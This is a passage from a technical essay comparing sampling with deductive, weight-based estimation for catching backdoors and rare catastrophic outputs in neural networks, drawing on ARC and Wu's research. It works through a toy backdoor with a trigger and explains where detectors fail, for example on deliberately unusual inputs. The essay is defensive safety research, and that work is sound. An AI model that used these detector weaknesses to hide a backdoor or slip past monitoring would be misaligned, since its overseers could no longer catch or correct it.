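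Importance sampling outperformed the deductive methods, but this result is weaker evidence about detection than it seems. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which can be impossible. For example, Wu describes a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A detector doesn't have to find the trigger, because the trigger is already in the input. However, all the methods Wu and Hilton tested start from a known target token, whereas a detector has to notice an anomaly that nobody has specified.

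### Training on a deduced accuracy

Wu's other experiment used deductive estimates to train networks. The task was to read a list of *n* random numbers and output the position of the second largest. The networks were recurrent, so they read one number at a time and updated a small set of *d* units after each. All had fewer than 100 weights, too few to do the task perfectly.

Accuracy is hard to improve directly by sampling. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes the network's answer on a given list, so accuracy measured on a sample stays flat and doesn't show how to adjust the weights. Developers therefore usually train on a substitute such as cross-entropy, which rewards the network for assigning a high probability to the right answer. But accuracy over the whole input distribution changes smoothly with the weights, so a formula for it would show which way to adjust them.

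For lists of three numbers, Wu can calculate the accuracy exactly. Multiplying all three numbers by the same positive factor changes neither the right answer nor the network's choice, so only the direction of the input matters, and each direction is a point on a sphere. Within a region where the same units are active and the same two numbers are the largest, the network's scores are linear functions of the input. The inputs in that region on which the network is right form a polygon on the sphere. A polygon with *N* sides and interior angles *a*₁, …, *a_N* has the area

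*a*₁ + … + *a_N* − (*N* − 2)π

The accuracy is the total area of these polygons divided by 4π, the area of the whole sphere. A network with three units applies nine ReLUs to a list of three numbers, so there are up to 512 combinations of active units, each with six choices for the two largest numbers.

Wu first trained this network on cross-entropy until it stopped improving, at 83.8% accuracy. Further training on the exact accuracy raised this to 85.4%, a gain of 1.58 percentage points. The best sampled alternative, a smoothed version of accuracy that Wu calls Sigmoid Separation loss, gained 0.93 points. But training on the exact accuracy was unstable. When Wu continued it, accuracy fell to 83.1% and took a while to recover.

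The exact calculation contains no approximation, so it cannot show whether approximate deduction works. For longer lists Wu used an estimator called Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning:

1. Divide the inputs according to which number is the largest and which is the second largest.
2. At each ReLU, split every group of inputs into those that make the unit active and those that don't. Calculate the probability, mean and covariance of each new group, and treat the group as Gaussian.
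3. Keep the 10,000 most probable groups and discard the rest.
4. For each remaining group, estimate the probability that the right answer gets the highest score, and average these probabilities with the groups' own probabilities as weights.

Wu compared the methods on 16 networks, which had three to six units and took lists of four to eight numbers. The deductive estimator usually improved on the accuracy that cross-entropy had reached, and it occasionally beat Sigmoid Separation loss too. Wu calls his results the first compelling example of deductive estimators prevailing over traditional machine learning techniques. This is fair as a comparison with cross-entropy, but Sigmoid Separation, a well-chosen sampled loss, gave the best result on most of the networks.

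On a network with four inputs and three units, the deductive estimator was the best training target, even though it underestimated the accuracy by many percentage points. Its estimate rose and fell with the true accuracy, which is enough for training. A detector might likewise work with a biased reference, provided the bias affects normal and anomalous inputs about equally.

### Networks with random weights

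According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by a researcher on that project, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler models, such as networks with random weights. Its main published result is the cumulant-based estimator of a network's average output that Wilson Wu and colleagues described in 2026.

The tests used Gaussian inputs on fully connected ReLU networks with 4 to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random sets of weights. Errors were measured against averages over about 17 billion inputs. The main comparison was with ordinary sampling using the same number of arithmetic operations.

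For networks with two hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the estimator had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. At 1,000 times, a calculation that uses as much compute as 10,000 runs of the network is as accurate as the average of 10 million runs. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads out the sampled inputs more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

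The advantage shrinks with depth. With eight hidden layers, the estimator did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and his co-authors conjecture that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ for *L* hidden layers of width *n* and cumulants up to order *K*. Doubling the depth would then cancel the benefit of doubling the width. They also prove that their method needs about *n* times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy if the depth is fixed, the network is wide enough and the target error is small. The proof covers polynomial activation functions but not the ReLU.

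Counting arithmetic operations makes the estimator look somewhat more efficient than it is in practice, because steps that make up a small share of the operations take most of the running time in the researchers' implementation. The researchers expect better programming to fix this.

The result closest to Wu and Hilton's problem concerns rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They gave the estimator about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Sampling becomes worse than guessing 0 once the probability falls below about one in 5,695. The estimator still had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, about two in a million. It outperformed all the other methods down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower.

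Covariance propagation failed on the rare outputs of trained language models, while this related but more elaborate method succeeded on rare outputs of random networks. The inputs also differed, with discrete tokens for the language models and Gaussian numbers for the random networks. But training seems to be part of the reason for the failure. Wilson Wu and his colleagues also used their estimator to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, and this worked slightly less well than ordinary training on samples. They suggest this may be because their guarantees hold only for random weights, and the small network's weights stop being random as soon as training starts.

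The result is limited evidence about detection, because networks with random weights have no learned mechanisms for a detector to distinguish.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center regards the random-network result as one instance of a general conjecture, which its 2025 post *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that a deductive estimator with a good enough explanation can always do at least as well as sampling.

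In the precise version, *M* is a type of network, θ is its weights, and the network takes two inputs, a context *c* and a random input *x*. The principle says that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than about the length of θ, such that

E_c[ (G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*(*c*, *x*)])² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x(*M*(*c*, *x*)) ]

The right-hand side is the squared error of averaging 1/ε² sampled outputs, and G may use only about as much computation as those samples would take. The context *c* is included so that π can't just contain the network's average output. G has to estimate a different average for each *c*, and π is too short to list them all.

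ARC asks only that deductive estimators match sampling, because some quantities have no structure to exploit. The post gives the example of a circuit whose average output depends on 1,024 effectively random computations. An estimator with time to run 512 of them can do only a little better than sampling.

Mechanistic estimates can have an enormous advantage over sampling when a problem has structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. A few million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives one in 10¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples. ARC therefore hopes that an estimator which always matches sampling will far outperform it on trained networks, because training gives them a lot of structure. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano makes the stronger conjecture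 that, as computation increases, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem.

So far ARC has reported success mainly on random problems. Besides random networks, these include estimating the share of directions that lie on the right side of all of a set of random planes, and the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula. ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network used one with a single, very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained. As of the 2025 post, ARC had made substantial progress on this case but had not solved it. The largest cumulants in this case may be of high order, so the explanation would have to include other facts about the network, which ARC believes can be learned while the network trains.

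Even a proof of the principle would not guarantee reliable detection, because the inequality only bounds the average error over random contexts. A detector has to be right about a particular input, which someone may have deliberately made unusual. An estimator could satisfy the inequality and still fail on such inputs.

### Deduced and sampled means and covariances

None of these papers compares a deduced reference with a sampled one in an anomaly detector, so for now we can compare them only through argument and small calculations.

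A defender can measure the means and covariances that a Mahalanobis detector needs, or calculate them from the weights, for example by covariance propagation. The typical error of a measured mean is σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation of the activation and *N* is the number of trusted inputs, so it shrinks towards 0 as *N* grows. The error of covariance propagation comes from treating activations as Gaussian, so more trusted inputs don't reduce it.

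In the two-layer network from earlier, covariance propagation estimates the average output as 0.197, when the true value is 0.153. Averaging over 50 sampled inputs gives the same typical error, and with 1,000 inputs the error falls to about 0.010, less than a quarter of the deductive error. Including the fourth cumulant makes the deductive estimate about as accurate as 150 samples. Deductive estimates do much better on wide random networks, but those comparisons give each method the same amount of computation. A defender calculates the reference once and then uses it for every input, so using a hundred times more computation on sampling may be acceptable.

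Better estimates of means and covariances also improve a detector only up to a point. In the earlier example where only one of 1,000 activations affects the output, the Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 0.65 with a perfect mean and covariance. If the defender estimates the covariance matrix from trusted inputs, the AUROC is about 0.61 with 2,000 inputs and 0.64 with 10,000. Perfect deductive estimates would therefore raise the AUROC by about 0.04 over the smaller trusted set and 0.01 over the larger one, far less than knowing which activation matters would.

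Errors in the deduced covariance could easily erase that small gain. If the calculation underestimates the variance by the same factor in every direction, all the distances grow in proportion and the ranking of inputs stays the same. But if it underestimates the variance much more in one direction than in the others, that direction will add too much to every input's distance, and its ordinary fluctuations can hide a real anomaly in another direction.

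A detector that uses only means and covariances should therefore benefit from deduction mainly when trusted inputs are scarce or the relevant event is rare.

### Rare events in the reference

The backdoor unit in the three-input example will probably not fire on any of 1,000 trusted inputs. If it doesn't, its measured mean and variance are both 0, while a calculation from the weights gives small positive values for both.

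This alone doesn't help catch the backdoor, since a unit that fires for the first time is conspicuous anyway. Deduced rates would help by distinguishing degrees of rarity. Suppose a harmless unit fires on one input in 4,900 and a backdoor unit on one in ten billion. In a record of 1,000 inputs, probably neither will fire. A detector with accurate deduced rates could ignore the harmless unit and flag the backdoor unit when they fire later, but it would still flag any harmless unit that fires as rarely as the backdoor unit.

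It is also unclear whether deduced rates would be accurate enough, because a method can get the mean and variance right but be badly wrong about how often extreme values occur. Suppose an activation has mean 0 and variance 1 but follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. It exceeds 5 about once in 2,400 inputs. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million, so a method that assumed a Gaussian would calculate a rate nearly 1,500 times too low. A detector using that rate would raise false alarms about harmless events.

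Covariance propagation chooses its Gaussian by Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average that depends mostly on typical inputs, so the approximation may leave out features that matter only in rare cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) post on tail risk gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be very informative about the chance of a catastrophe but almost irrelevant to ordinary inputs. ARC proposes replacing the divergence with a measure that gives more weight to whatever affects the probability of catastrophe, but leaves the definition of that measure as a major open question.

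### Describing the normal inputs

A deductive estimator also needs a mathematical description of the inputs. In the published experiments, the researchers had one because they chose the input distributions themselves. A trusted set is usually just a collection of examples, such as photographs or questions, with no such description.

Detection depends heavily on the choice of distribution. In Wu and Hilton's English prompts, each word is drawn independently, so a typical prompt is a jumble of common words. A reference calculated for such prompts could make a grammatical sentence look like an anomaly.

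Wu suggests a way around this for training, with the example of a classifier for cat breeds. Nobody can write down the distribution of cat pictures, but developers could train a generative model that turns a vector of Gaussian random numbers into a picture and its label. The classifier's accuracy on these artificial pictures is a well-defined mathematical quantity, so a deductive estimator could in principle estimate it. If the artificial pictures resemble real ones closely enough, improving the classifier's accuracy on them should also improve its accuracy on real pictures.

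A detector could use the same idea by treating the generator and the monitored model as one long network and calculating the activations from the generator's random inputs. The estimator would then have to follow the distribution through the generator's layers too. Image generators often apply a large network many times, and the random-network estimator already did worse than sampling at eight hidden layers in some settings. If the trusted photographs never show a vault under red lighting, the generator probably won't produce one either, and the calculated reference will cover red lighting no better than a sampled one.

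Another option, which takes less computation, is to summarise real data by its means and covariances. Wu and colleagues cite 2022 work by Fischer and others, who did this separately for each class in data sets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used the summaries to train small networks. This suits covariance propagation, which starts from a mean and a covariance. But it replaces real images of sevens, for example, with an average seven plus Gaussian noise, which may activate the network quite differently.

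Having a description of the inputs also weakens the case for deduction when trusted inputs are scarce. A defender who can generate inputs from that description can run the model on a million new ones, so sampling is no longer limited by the size of the trusted set. A sampling-based detector would also get much of the benefit of a good input distribution. Deduction would keep an advantage only for events too rare to appear in as many runs as the defender can do.

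The quirky-model tasks that leave room for improvement are also the hardest to describe formally. Random numbers and a template are enough to produce the arithmetic questions, but the sentiment task would require a generator of realistic text.

### Separating reasons

Any larger gain would have to come from separating the reasons for an output, as ARC originally intended. The experiments so far have barely tested this. Working from the weights doesn't by itself let a deductive estimator separate those reasons. For example, if the input distribution consists of a single input, the variances and covariances are 0, and covariance propagation reproduces the network's activations exactly. It would predict a backdoor's output as accurately as any other, so the detector still needs an explanation that leaves the backdoor out.

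Wu's pruning method comes closest to anomaly detection, although he built it for training. A detector could discard the least probable groups of inputs in the same way and flag every new input that belongs to a discarded group.

This works well on the three-input backdoor example. There are two groups, one where the backdoor unit is off (99.98% probability) and one where it is on (0.02%). Discarding the second group leaves only the normal task, so the detector flags inputs with the trigger and passes the harmless input (4, 0, 0). Discarding groups by probability also avoids the earlier problem that the backdoor accounts for a noticeable share of the variance because its outputs are large.

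The idea stops working in larger networks. Even the largest network in Wu's experiments, which has six units and reads lists of eight numbers, applies 48 ReLUs to each input, which allows up to 281 trillion combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. If the probability is spread over many of them, the 10,000 groups that the method keeps will cover only a small share of normal inputs, and the detector will flag most of the rest. It would have to merge groups in which the network works the same way, but identifying them requires a definition of a mechanism, which ARC still lacks.
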